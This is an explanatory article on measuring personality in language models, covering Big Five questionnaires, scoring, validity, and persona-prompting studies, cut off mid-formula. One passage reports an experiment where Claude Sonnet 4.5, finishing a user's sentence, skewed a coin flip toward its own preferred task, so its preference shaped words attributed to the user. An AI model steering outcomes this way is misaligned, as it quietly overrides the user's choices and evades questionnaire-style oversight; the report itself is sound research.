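# Personality and gender in role-playing language models

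## What does it mean for a language model to have a personality?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates which word, or piece of a word, comes next. By repeating that step, it can write answers, stories and dialogue. Since the early 2020s, psychologists and computer scientists have given language models the personality questionnaires that people fill in, and have told the models to play characters such as an introvert, a worrier, a man or a woman. The results matter to firms such as Character AI and Replika, whose users talk to virtual characters, and to social scientists who hope to use models in place of human subjects. Researchers still disagree about what a personality would be in a language model, partly because they use the word while measuring different things.

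Chat models go through two stages of training. In pre-training, the network learns to continue text from an enormous body of human writing. The resulting base model will continue a recipe or an argument as readily as a helpful reply. Post-training then uses sample conversations and feedback on the network's replies to adjust it until it fairly reliably writes the replies of a helpful AI talking to a user. That helpful AI is the default assistant, the character a chat model plays unless someone assigns it another.

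A persona prompt is an instruction that assigns a model another personality. *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used prompts that began "You are a character who is", followed by five descriptions such as "introverted" or "emotionally stable". A model acting under such an instruction is a persona, and the answers that the study's personas gave to a personality questionnaire largely matched their prompts.

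### The Big Five and how a questionnaire scores them

Most of this research describes personality by five broad traits, the Big Five. In *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, John, Naumann and Soto (2008) trace these traits back to 1936, when Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an English dictionary and listed almost 18,000 terms that distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Later researchers shortened the list, had people rate themselves and each other on the remaining words, and looked for groups of words whose ratings rose and fell together. They repeatedly found five. Each trait covers many narrower characteristics, called facets.

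The Big Five summarise how people describe one another, and a language model learns from such descriptions. It could reproduce their patterns (people called talkative also tend to be called outgoing, and people called careless also tend to be called disorganised) without having anything like a temperament.

The Big Five Inventory, or BFI, measures the five traits with 44 short phrases. Each phrase completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who…", and the respondent rates their agreement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The answers a person or model gives about itself are called a self-report.

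| Trait | What it covers | Item that raises the score | Reverse-keyed item | Score from answering 5 to every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Breadth and originality of mental life | Has an active imagination | Has few artistic interests | 4.2 |
| Conscientiousness | Impulse control, planning, order | Does a thorough job | Tends to be lazy | 3.2 |
| Extraversion | Sociability, energy, assertiveness | Is talkative | Tends to be quiet | 3.5 |
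| Agreeableness | Trust, kindness, modesty | Has a forgiving nature | Starts quarrels with others | 3.2 |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety, sadness, tension | Worries a lot | Is relaxed, handles stress well | 3.5 |

Suppose a persona answers 4 to "Is talkative" and 2 to "Tends to be quiet", the two extraversion items. The scorer records the first answer as 4. Agreement with the second item indicates lower extraversion, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 6 and also records 4. The trait score is the average over all the trait's items, here (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. A second respondent who answers 4 to both items gets 4 and 2, for an average of 3.

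That second respondent shows why questionnaires include reverse-keyed items. Some respondents favour one end of the scale whatever the item says. A balanced set of items would cancel this response bias, but the BFI isn't perfectly balanced. Only two of its ten openness items are reverse-keyed, so a respondent who agrees strongly with everything scores 4.2 on openness and appears imaginative. In people the problem is minor. When John and colleagues corrected for it, the agreement between different questionnaires hardly changed. The bias may be much stronger in a model. Reverse-keying also doesn't correct for social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, because a respondent with this bias will agree with "thorough" and disagree with "lazy".

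Researchers can give a model a questionnaire item in a simple prompt. A typical one, printed in *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, a review of the field by Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), contains the statement, the five options and a request to write a number. Many chat models decline questions about their own opinions, so some researchers tell the model to reply with only the number. Besides the BFI, the most common questionnaire is the IPIP-NEO, whose long form has 300 items. A newer version of the BFI relabels neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness", according to Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*.

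### Reliability and validity

A score is worth little unless the measurement gives consistent results, which is its reliability. One check is to repeat the test. People who take the BFI twice, three months apart, produce scores that correlate at .85 on average, according to John and colleagues (a correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move in perfect step, 0 that they are unrelated). Another check is whether the items of one scale agree with each other, and the usual statistic for that is Cronbach's alpha:

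$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. When items vary together, the totals vary more and alpha approaches 1. Suppose a scale has eight items, each with variance 1, and every pair has a covariance of 0.4. The total then has variance 8 + 56 × 0.4 = 30.4, and alpha is (8/7) × (1 − 8/30.4), or about .84. If the covariance is 0.1 instead, alpha is about .47. The BFI scales have alphas of .75 to .90 in North American samples.

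Cronbach's alpha is calculated from respondents who differ, and one model counts as one respondent. A model that gives identical answers on every run is highly consistent, but all the variances are zero, so alpha is undefined. Researchers therefore run the same model under many different prompts and treat each prompt as a separate respondent. The resulting alpha describes that set of personas and depends partly on how varied a set the researchers chose.

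A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. A test's validity is how well it measures what its makers say it measures. Five kinds of evidence for validity appear in research on language models.

- **Content validity**: the items cover the trait. The nine agreeableness items of the BFI touch at least five of the six facets in a longer, well-established questionnaire.
- **Convergent validity**: different measures of the same trait agree. John and colleagues had 829 Berkeley undergraduates fill in three Big Five questionnaires, and scores for the same trait correlated at .75 on average.
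- **Discriminant validity**: measures of different traits don't agree much. In the same students the average was .19.
- **Structural validity**: the items fall into the groups that the theory predicts. For the BFI, a statistical search for items that vary together should return five groups matching the five traits.
- **Predictive validity**: the score forecasts something outside the test. In people, conscientiousness predicts college grades, job performance and even length of life.

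The .75 in that list is slightly inflated because the same students filled in all three questionnaires. When John and colleagues compared people's own answers with ratings from three acquaintances, the correlation for the same trait averaged .55 (.67 for extraversion, .47 for conscientiousness). That is far above the .09 between different traits, but it shows that people's answers match their own answers on another questionnaire more closely than they match other people's ratings. Two matching self-reports from a model are therefore not evidence of how the model behaves.

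### Two tools for comparing personas

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two group averages in units of the spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

If one group of people averages 3.6 on extraversion and another 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each, d is 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If personas prompted to be extraverted average 4.4 and those prompted to be introverted average 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, d is 5. Jiang and colleagues found d above 4 on every trait among personas played by GPT-4. A large d can come from a wide gap between the averages or from a narrow spread within the groups, and personas built from near-identical prompts tend to have a narrow spread. Persona experiments and studies of human groups therefore apply the same formula to quite different populations.

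Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that analyzes free text. It uses lists of words for psychological categories and reports what percentage of a text's words fall in each. The anxiety list includes "worry", "fear" and "afraid", so a 250-word story that uses those words five times scores 2% for anxiety. The method is crude, since "I was never afraid" counts the same as "I was afraid", and one word can belong to several lists ("work" counts towards both achievement and lifestyle). But it doesn't depend on the model describing itself, so it is a useful check on self-report.

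### What carries the trait

"The model is agreeable" could describe an assigned persona, the default assistant, or the underlying network across all the characters it writes. A questionnaire measures the persona if the prompt assigns one and the default assistant otherwise. Researchers have often written as if the results without a persona prompt described the network.

The default assistant does seem to be a definite character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it inside three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, with five persona prompts per role and 240 questions per prompt. They averaged the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, over the 1,200 answers for each role, then found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, that direction ran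 from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was close to the consultant end, within 3% of the whole range. When the researchers used traits instead of roles, the traits at the assistant's end included "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm", and those at the far end included "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". The assistant also differed between makers, with Gemma's closest to calm and methodical and Llama's closest to patient and diplomatic.

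A model given a persona can still act partly like the default assistant. When the models in this study were told to be a lawyer, for instance, they typically offered legal advice but still introduced themselves as language models. A researcher who gives that "lawyer" a questionnaire may be collecting the default assistant's answers rather than the persona's.

The evidence that the underlying model has a personality is weaker. Lu and colleagues steered two base models along the direction they had found in post-trained models, while the base models completed sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both produced more words related to agreeableness. Gemma also produced fewer related to extraversion and neuroticism, and Llama fewer related to openness. So the ingredients of the default assistant probably exist before post-training. But that doesn't amount to a base model having a personality,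 since the same network can write the opposite kind of character just as well.

### What "stable" can mean

Psychologists expect a trait to last. For a model, this could mean giving the same answers to a repeated or reworded test, showing the same trait across different tasks, or keeping the trait through a long conversation.

It is easy for a model to give consistent answers when a test is simply repeated. Unlike a person retested after three months, a model does not change between runs unless the company updates its parameters. Its answers vary mostly because of chance in the choice of words, which the user can reduce with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model picks the most likely next word nearly every time, so repeated runs are almost guaranteed to agree. Rewording the items or shuffling the options is a far more informative check.

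To be consistent across tasks, an introverted persona should score low on extraversion and also write a story, or turn down an invitation, the way an introvert might. Long conversations present a separate difficulty, because each new message adds to the text that the model is continuing and the persona prompt becomes a smaller part of it. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation and no persona prompt. The default assistant stayed in its usual region during conversations about coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

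*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists six criteria for a human personality trait: it is stable over time, is consistent across situations, is internal, differs between individuals, influences behaviour, and fairly summarises that behaviour. The paper concludes that language models fully meet none of them. It is a short position paper, and for most of the criteria it cites studies on both sides. Its standard is equivalence with human personality, and it accepts that a model could fall short of this and still have regular habits worth measuring.

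### A role or a regularity

On one view, a model's personality is a part it plays. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot continues a script as the script's character plausibly would. They compare it to an improviser more than to an actor who has studied a part, because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, and then asks it to reveal the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, so it had never "thought of" one object. Shanahan and his colleagues also find no "true authentic voice" of the base model behind the characters.

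The same method works for traits. We can ask a persona whether it enjoys parties, then regenerate the reply many times from the same point in the conversation. If the replies agree, the earlier conversation had fixed the trait, at least for that conversation, but if they clearly sound like different people, it hadn't.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and set post-training aside. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies a similar idea to today's assistants. In their account, pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, whose traits then largely determine how the assistant behaves. Such a role could be very stable.

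The other view is that a personality is a measurable regularity of output, whatever produces it. Wen and colleagues point out that testing a model normally assumes that it acquired a personality in training and that tests made for humans can measure it. Someone who defines personality as a regularity of output can drop most of the first assumption. The Big Five are a precedent in psychology, since John and colleagues describe them as mainly descriptive, summarising regularities in behaviour without explaining their cause. The second assumption is harder to drop, and researchers have good reasons to doubt it.

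These views conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest, because a well-played role is itself a regularity, but they call for different evidence. Personality scores support the regularity view if they stay stable when the questions are reworded and predict what the model writes in an unrelated task. They count against it if they change with the order of the answer options or predict nothing. The role-play view gains support if a one-line instruction can move a trait from one end of its scale to the other, and if the resulting characters resemble those in human writing, including the stereotypes. The drift that Lu and colleagues observed also fits this view well, since the content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was.

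A trait that shows up whichever character is speaking would count against role-play. Marks and colleagues describe a possible case. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless task that the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours and a harmful one that it avoids, stopped just before the result, and had the model finish the user's sentence. The model continued with the side that led to the favoured task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the set-up, while the base model stayed near even odds. The assistant's preference had therefore affected words attributed to the user, an effect that nobody could have found by giving the assistant a questionnaire. However, Marks and colleagues don't think that observations like this settle much, and a preference between tasks is very different from a Big Five trait.

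## Can a model play a personality it is assigned?

If a model's personality is a role, a one-line instruction should be enough to move a trait from one end of its scale to the other. Jiang and colleagues at MIT and Stanford were among the first to test this with both a questionnaire and free writing, and much of the later research builds on their experiment. Their first version, from May 2023, used female and male personas. The full study, from June 2024, left out gender and compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that newer ones have long since replaced.

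### The set-up

Each persona prompt took one description from each of five pairs: extroverted or introverted, agreeable or antagonistic, conscientious or unconscientious, neurotic or emotionally stable, and open or closed to experience. This gives 32 combinations. The researchers created ten personas for each combination, so each model played 320. The ten personas for a combination had the same prompt and differed only because the models chose words with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.7.

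For each trait, 160 personas had the high label and 160 the low one, with the other four traits evenly balanced between the two groups, so those four assigned traits can't explain a difference in writing between the groups. Comparisons between people are harder to interpret because human traits are somewhat correlated. Extraverts may also be a little less neurotic than introverts, for example, which makes it hard to say which trait caused a difference in their writing.

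Jiang and colleagues asked every persona to complete the 44-item BFI and write an 800-word personal story. The BFI's wording was slightly plainer than the standard one ("Talks a lot" instead of "Is talkative"), and the instructions were to reply in numbers, without explanation. For the story, they told the model not to mention its personality traits explicitly.

### Differences too large for people

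The personas' test scores were consistent with their prompts on all five traits. On extraversion, the extroverted and introverted personas differed by d = 7.81 when GPT-3.5 played them and by d = 5.47 when GPT-4 did, both far above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect.

The models' d values of 7.81 and 5.47 are higher than would be possible if their personas varied as much as people do. *Development of Personality in Early and Middle Adulthood* (Srivastava, John and colleagues, 2003) analysed Big Five questionnaires that 132,515 adults had filled in online. The standard deviation for extraversion in that sample was between 0.85 and 0.90, according to a medical paper that cites it, *Depression, anxiety, and associated factors in patients with diabetes*. On a scale from 1 to 5, two group averages can't be more than 4 points apart, so with a standard deviation of 0.85, d can't exceed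 4 / 0.85, or about 4.7. A d of 7.81 implies a standard deviation within the groups of at most 0.51, and a d of 5.47 implies one of at most 0.73.

Introverts and extraverts differ in extraversion by definition, so the difference between two countries or two age groups would be an unfair benchmark for these figures. A better one is the difference between the upper and lower halves of a human population. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the two halves are 1.60 population standard deviations apart and the standard deviation within each half is 0.60 of the population's, so d is about 2.6. To reach GPT-4's 5.47, a researcher would have to leave out the middle of the population and compare roughly the most extraverted 23% with the least extraverted 23%. Reaching GPT-3.5's 7.81 would require comparing the top eighth with the bottom eighth.

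So the word "extroverted" in a prompt produces very extraverted characters who resemble each other, rather than the ordinary range of extraverted people, most of whom are only mildly so. These characters fit the definition of caricature in *CoMPosT* (2023), a study of how models simulate people, which is an exaggeration of a subject's defining characteristics that makes the subject easier to identify. But the d values alone don't prove caricature, because repeated runs of one prompt naturally vary little and the prompt offered no way to be "slightly introverted". Later methods, such as the one in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), try to control a trait more finely.

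This also means that a larger d doesn't mark a better performance. GPT-3.5 separated its extraverts and introverts more sharply than GPT-4 did, but a good actor asked to play an introvert wouldn't play the most extreme introvert possible.

Jiang and colleagues also gave the test to personas played by LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, and these results are in some ways more informative. The table's last column shows the range of average scores in the sample of American adults.

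| Trait | LLaMA 2, high label | LLaMA 2, low label | Cohen's d | American adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.55 | 2.84 | 2.86 | 3.10–3.31 |
| Agreeableness | 4.14 | 3.69 | 1.34 | 3.64–4.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.05 | 3.73 | 1.16 | 3.45–3.93 |
| Neuroticism | 2.70 | 2.06 | 1.63 | 2.92–3.32 |
| Openness | 4.47 | 3.58 | 2.61 | 3.79–3.96 |

All five effects are large by the usual convention, but the "antagonistic" personas were about as agreeable as ordinary adults, and the "unconscientious" ones about as conscientious. The "neurotic" personas described themselves as calmer than the average adult. The "conscientious" and "unconscientious" personas differed by only 0.32 points on conscientiousness, but d was above 1 because the scores varied so little. The large effect size therefore doesn't show that LLaMA 2 can play a careless character.

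The labels that didn't work were the unflattering ones. LLaMA 2 seems to have kept much of the default assistant's pleasant character under every persona. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) used a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions and similarly found that prompts had limited success in producing low conscientiousness or high psychopathy. The simplest explanation is that post-training rewards a model for being helpful and careful, and a short instruction can't fully undo this.

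### Does the questionnaire only hand the prompt back?

All the scores so far may show only that the model can repeat its prompt. Researchers tell the model that its character is introverted, for example, and then give it a questionnaire with items about introversion.

The objection is mostly wrong as a literal claim about copying. The handout *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* prints all 44 items in the standard wording, and only one, "Is emotionally stable, not easily upset", uses a phrase from the persona prompts. The others describe habits and moods. A model given a persona prompt containing the word "unconscientious" has to infer that the persona should agree with "Is easily distracted" and disagree with "Perseveres until the task is finished".

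But that step requires only knowing what the words mean. A student who knows the word "conscientious" could fill in the BFI for an imaginary conscientious person, and nobody would take the result as a measurement of the student. A persona's score therefore reflects whether the model understands the words and follows the prompt, rather than a personality. The LLaMA 2 results show that doing both is not trivial.

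Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested how well models can tell from an item's wording which trait it measures. They first showed models an item and a trait definition and asked whether the item measured that trait. For the 44 BFI items, the models reached an average F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The researchers then rewrote the items to hide the trait. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say.

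Eight open models answered both versions without a Big Five persona. The trait an item belonged to accounted for an average of 49% of the variation in a model's answers to the original items, and 24% for the rewritten items. Random grouping would account for about 9%. The share fell in all eight models, so about half of the apparent structure disappeared when the wording was less obvious.

The rewording may not have caused this drop only by hiding the trait, because a rewritten item can also be a worse item. Many talkative people don't outlast everyone else in a conversation, so they could honestly agree with the original and disagree with the replacement. But the models still recognised the trait behind many of the rewritten items (the F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.68 when all eight models did the task), so some of the remaining 24% may come from the wording too. These were default assistants,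 and a recognisable item should be even easier to answer "correctly" when the prompt also names the trait.

Another approach is to switch questionnaires. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models write persona descriptions from answers to a short questionnaire, the EPQR-A. When the personas took the same test, they generally preserved the intended profile, but the descriptions closely mirrored some of the test items, so the personas may have simply repeated them. The study also gave some of the personas a different questionnaire, the BFI. Extraversion and neuroticism carried over, which rules out simple repetition of sentences for those two traits, though a model could still fill in both questionnaires by matching words associated with the same trait.

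The scores therefore show at most that the models understood the labels and applied them across 44 items. To find out whether an assigned trait affects a model's other behavior, researchers need a task in which the model doesn't describe itself.

### The traits in the stories

The stories were supposed to test whether a model could show its assigned personality without naming it, and for GPT-3.5 they largely failed. Despite the instruction not to, GPT-3.5 named the assigned traits outright in 309 of its 320 stories (96.56%). A narrator who says she is an introvert is only repeating the prompt. GPT-4 named the traits in 102 of its 320 stories (31.87%), so the other 218 had to show them in some other way, if they showed them at all.

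Jiang and colleagues ran all the stories through LIWC, looked for word categories that were more frequent under one label than under its opposite, and compared these markers with those in a set of human essays whose writers had known Big Five scores. In the human essays, 31 categories were markers of conscientiousness. GPT-3.5's stories shared only one of them, which is no better than chance, since a test with the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two matches by accident. GPT-4's stories shared 11, which is clearly better than chance but still only about a third of the human markers. On extraversion and agreeableness, however, GPT-3.5 had the larger overlap with the human essays.

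The comparison has a serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge: the people and the models answered different prompts. A request for a personal story invites events, other characters and an ending, which a writer with another assignment may not need. Some human markers could be missing from the stories because of the genre, and finding out how many would require asking people of known personality to write to the same prompt.

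The individual markers are more revealing than the totals. Words about achievement correlated with conscientiousness in the personas' stories but not in the human essays. Striving for achievement is part of the textbook description of a conscientious person, so the models seem to have written from that description. Neurotic people used more words about sadness than stable people did. GPT-4's personas followed this pattern, but GPT-3.5's reversed it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models tend to display a persona's strong characteristics, while human personalities are more nuanced and vary more between individuals.

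For most traits, the personas' questionnaire scores correlated moderately with the language in their stories. Among GPT-4's personas, openness correlated at .55 with words about curiosity, conscientiousness at .36 with words about achievement, and agreeableness at −.51 with words about conflict. These correlations are fairly strong for word counts, and they show that the prompt affected the writing as well as the test answers.

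LLaMA 2 also behaved differently, using more positive emotion words when assigned higher extraversion, agreeableness or openness, and fewer when assigned higher neuroticism. The correlations were between .43 and .50 in size. Conscientiousness had almost no effect. The prompts combined the traits evenly, so the pattern can't be explained by cheerful characters also being open-minded more often. The model appears to have treated the four traits other than conscientiousness as a single contrast between pleasant and unpleasant characters.

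The caricature is easy to see in the stories themselves. Jiang and colleagues print the openings of ten GPT-4 stories, one for each label, chosen mostly because readers had identified the trait easily. Four of the ten contain the word "solitude". Four narrators call a place their "sanctuary": a coffee shop for the antagonistic one, a library for the conscientious one, and a small apartment for both the emotionally stable one and the one closed to experience. In the introverted and the closed stories, a neighbour named Mrs. Jenkins interrupts a narrator who is at home with a book. Each character has five traits, but whenever introversion is one of them, it seems to dominate the others and looks much the same each time.

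### What human readers noticed

A word counter may detect a trait in a story that human readers don't notice. Jiang and colleagues therefore asked people to judge GPT-4 stories. They took 32, one for each combination of traits, and excluded any that contained words such as "introvert" or "neurotic". Five people read each story and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on each trait. The 39 readers were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific. Only some of them knew that an AI had written the stories.

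For readers who didn't know, the researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a vote for the high label and a 1 or 2 as a vote for the low one. Individual readers were right 68% of the time about extraversion, 51% about agreeableness, and close to 50% about the other three traits. The researchers treat 50% as chance, which may be slightly too high because a 3 counted as neutral. If neutral answers count as wrong, a reader who picks among the five numbers at random will be right only 40% of the time.

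With a majority vote among the five readers, accuracy rose to 84% for extraversion and 69% for agreeableness, and it improved for the other three traits too. The extraversion figure is solid and about what one would expect from pooling, since five independent readers who are each right 68% of the time will produce a correct majority about 81% of the time. The agreeableness figure is less reliable. It corresponds to 22 stories out of 32, and random guessing would do at least that well about once in forty tries. With five traits tested, the chance of at least one such result is higher.

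The researchers also correlated the readers' ratings with the personas' BFI scores:

| Trait | Correlation, AI author not disclosed | Correlation, AI author disclosed | Average rating, not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .64 | .42 | 3.22 |
| Agreeableness | .33 | .32 | 3.42 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .20 | 3.86 |
| Neuroticism | .23 | .17 | 2.76 |
| Openness | .22 | not significant | 3.54 |

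Only extraversion came through clearly. The readers hardly agreed about the other traits. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was .11 for extraversion and between −.03 and .04 for the others.

The last column helps to explain why. Half of the stories came from personas with the low label on each trait, so the average rating should have been about 3. For conscientiousness it was 3.86. Readers mostly saw the writers as conscientious, even when the prompt had called for the opposite. In the one sample story from an unconscientious persona, the narrator organises a company retreat with no schedule, and only two of five readers recognised the trait. This may be partly because GPT-4 wrote tidy, correct and well-constructed stories for every character, which a careless person probably wouldn't do. One reader who didn't know an AI had written the stories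 complained about a different inconsistency, in which a narrator started out loving chaos and company and ended up wanting predictability and time alone.

Telling readers that the writer was an AI lowered their accuracy by varying amounts, and the correlation for extraversion fell from .64 to .42. Readers also found the stories markedly less personal, although their ratings for readability and believability hardly changed. So the impression of a personality came partly from the text and partly from what readers believed about its source. Jiang and colleagues didn't find out why, but readers may look less hard for a person behind the text once they think there isn't one.

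GPT-4 identified extraversion with 97% accuracy, far better than the human readers. Since GPT-4 had also written the stories, it may have been detecting its own conventions for portraying an extravert. Its ratings also showed bias in other ways. It gave every story the maximum of 5 for cohesiveness, and it rated GPT-4's stories higher than people did on every quality in the study.

### Limits of the study and two successors

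Jiang and colleagues list several limitations. They relied on closed models because LLaMA 2 repeated itself from story to story, followed instructions loosely and kept naming its traits. They had ten stories per combination, all in English, and could afford human readers for only a small part of them. They knew little about the readers' own personalities, which might affect how readers judge someone else's. Answering a questionnaire and writing a story are both solitary tasks, so the study can't show how a persona behaves when another person replies.

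Another problem is that the personalities were invented, so the experiment had no real introvert's story to use as a target. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) replaces the five labels with real people's detailed test profiles, using a six-trait system called HEXACO, which counts honesty and humility together as a separate trait. Models wrote life stories from these profiles, and the personality signal could be recovered from the text. To check that neither biographical details nor memorised questionnaire items explained the result, the researchers had independent models match masked versions of the material, and the signal remained. The content of the stories also correlated with how the real people behaved in conversation. This answers the objection about repeated prompts better than anything in the 2024 study, because it ties the model's writing to human behaviour outside the test.

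*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) studies dialogue rather than stories. Naming a Big Five trait in the prompt generally raised the score for that trait in the conversation that followed. The effect was clearest for openness and neuroticism, two of the traits that readers could barely detect in GPT-4's stories, and weaker for conscientiousness and agreeableness. Which traits a model can convey therefore seems to depend on the model, the task or the scoring method, and the strong 2024 result for extraversion may not hold elsewhere. Conscientiousness, however, was weak in the dialogues, the GPT-4 stories and LLaMA 2's personas.

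## Can the strength of a trait be set, and does it carry over to other tasks?

Jiang and colleagues' prompts turned a trait on or off, but a designer who wants a slightly reserved tutor, or a researcher who wants a realistic sample, needs finer control over its strength. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), by Gregory Serapio-García, Mustafa Safdari and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, is the most thorough attempt to provide that control. Its results are the best evidence that personality questionnaires work on language models, partly because the team checked the questionnaires before relying on them.

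### Two questionnaires and 18 models

The models came from Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and the newest was GPT-4o, from 2024. Six were base models. The other twelve had gone through instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of instructions and good responses.

To get varied answers from one model, the researchers combined every questionnaire item in a prompt with one of 50 short self-descriptions, one of five introductions and one of five ways of listing the answers, giving 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The self-descriptions were mostly trivia, such as liking mushroom ravioli best or blogging about saltwater aquariums. Each respondent answered 419 items, made up of the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 75 items on related subjects such as aggression and creativity.

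The models saw one item at a time, so they couldn't look back at their earlier answers to keep them consistent, as a person can. With Google's models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers and recorded the most likely one. They restricted the other models to the listed options. So no model could reply in its own words, as chatbots normally do.

The table gives the range of Cronbach's alpha across the five IPIP-NEO scales, the average correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait, and how much higher that correlation is than those between different traits.

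| Model | Cronbach's alpha | Same-trait correlation | Lead over different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −.55 to .67 | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .75 to .93 | .69 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .84 to .96 | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .95 to .98 | .90 | .51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .88 to .95 | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .95 to .97 | .90 | .48 |

Instruction tuning made the biggest difference. PaLM's scores were useless, but those of Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, were consistent at the same model size. The three Llama 2 base models had same-trait correlations of about zero, while their chat versions had correlations of .59, .82 and .82. Larger instruction-tuned models generally did better. The base models' poor results are hard to interpret because a base model may not respond to the prompt as a test.

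The alphas are less impressive than they look, because each IPIP-NEO scale has 60 items, and with that many, an average correlation of about .35 between items is enough for an alpha of .97. The last column is more worrying. GPT-4o's lead of .48 means that its scores on *different* traits still correlated at about .42 in absolute value (about .56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo), compared with .19 among the Berkeley students in John and colleagues' study. A change of prompt that shifts one trait apparently shifts the others too, much as LLaMA 2 blurred most of the traits together in its stories.

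Scores on the additional questionnaires mostly correlated with Big Five scores as they do in people. In the larger instruction-tuned models, more agreeable respondents reported less aggression, and Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at .74 with valuing achievement. But here too, a model could produce these correlations just by knowing what the words mean. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised the problem of validating one questionnaire with another, so they also looked at the models' other writing.

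### Nine levels of a trait

To set the strength of traits, the researchers compiled 104 adjectives that describe their high or low ends, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. Most came from earlier research on how English speakers describe personality. Adding "a bit", "very" or "extremely" gave nine levels for each trait. For extraversion, level 1 used terms such as "extremely silent" and "extremely unenergetic", and level 9 used terms such as "extremely talkative" and "extremely energetic". The model then took the IPIP-NEO personality questionnaire.

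In eleven of the twelve instruction-tuned models, the requested level and the measured score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. But rank correlation measures only order, so a model whose score rose slightly at each level, from 2.9 at level 1 to 3.1 at level 9, would have a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore also measured the distance between the median scores at levels 1 and 9, which can't exceed 4 points. The distance was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.78 for the weakest model, Mistral 7B Instruct.

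Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model than setting one. When the prompt set only agreeableness, Flan-PaLM 8B's median score went from 2.37 at the lowest level to 4.12 at the highest. When the prompt also set the other four traits, it went from 2.88 to 3.52. With all five traits set, the scores of GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B still moved by at least 2.5 points on average.

### From the questionnaire to social media posts

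The researchers then had the largest model in each family write 25 social media updates for each of the same 2,250 character prompts. Apply Magic Sauce, a program that estimates personality from text, scored the updates. Questionnaire scores and text scores correlated at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. The requested trait levels also correlated with the text scores, with average rank correlations ranging from .68 for Flan-PaLM 540B to .82 for GPT-4o. The weakest correlation was .47, for openness in Flan-PaLM's posts.

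This is good evidence that the prompt affects more than test answers, but it isn't evidence that a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour better than a person's do. The model's prompt contained the same adjectives during both tasks, which gave the two outputs a strong common cause that people's questionnaire answers and posts don't have. Flan-PaLM's posts at the lowest level of openness also expressed conservative political views, which nobody had requested.

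In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in a real task when given the same prompt.

### What training adds to prompting

A developer can also train a personality into a model. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that many persona prompts borrow their wording from the questionnaires used to test the models, and that lines such as "You are the life of the party" describe social behavior that doesn't apply to a program. They wanted models to learn a trait from the writing of people who have it.

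They began with 846,304 Facebook posts by people with known Big Five scores, and trained five copies of Llama 3 8B on them, one per trait, to write like high or low scorers. Next they took 10,000 everyday scenes from SODA, a collection of dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They kept one speaker's line and generated new replies to it. At each step, an ordinary model and one of the specialised copies both scored every possible next word, and the program combined the scores:

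$$z_{\text{combined}} = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{expert}}$$

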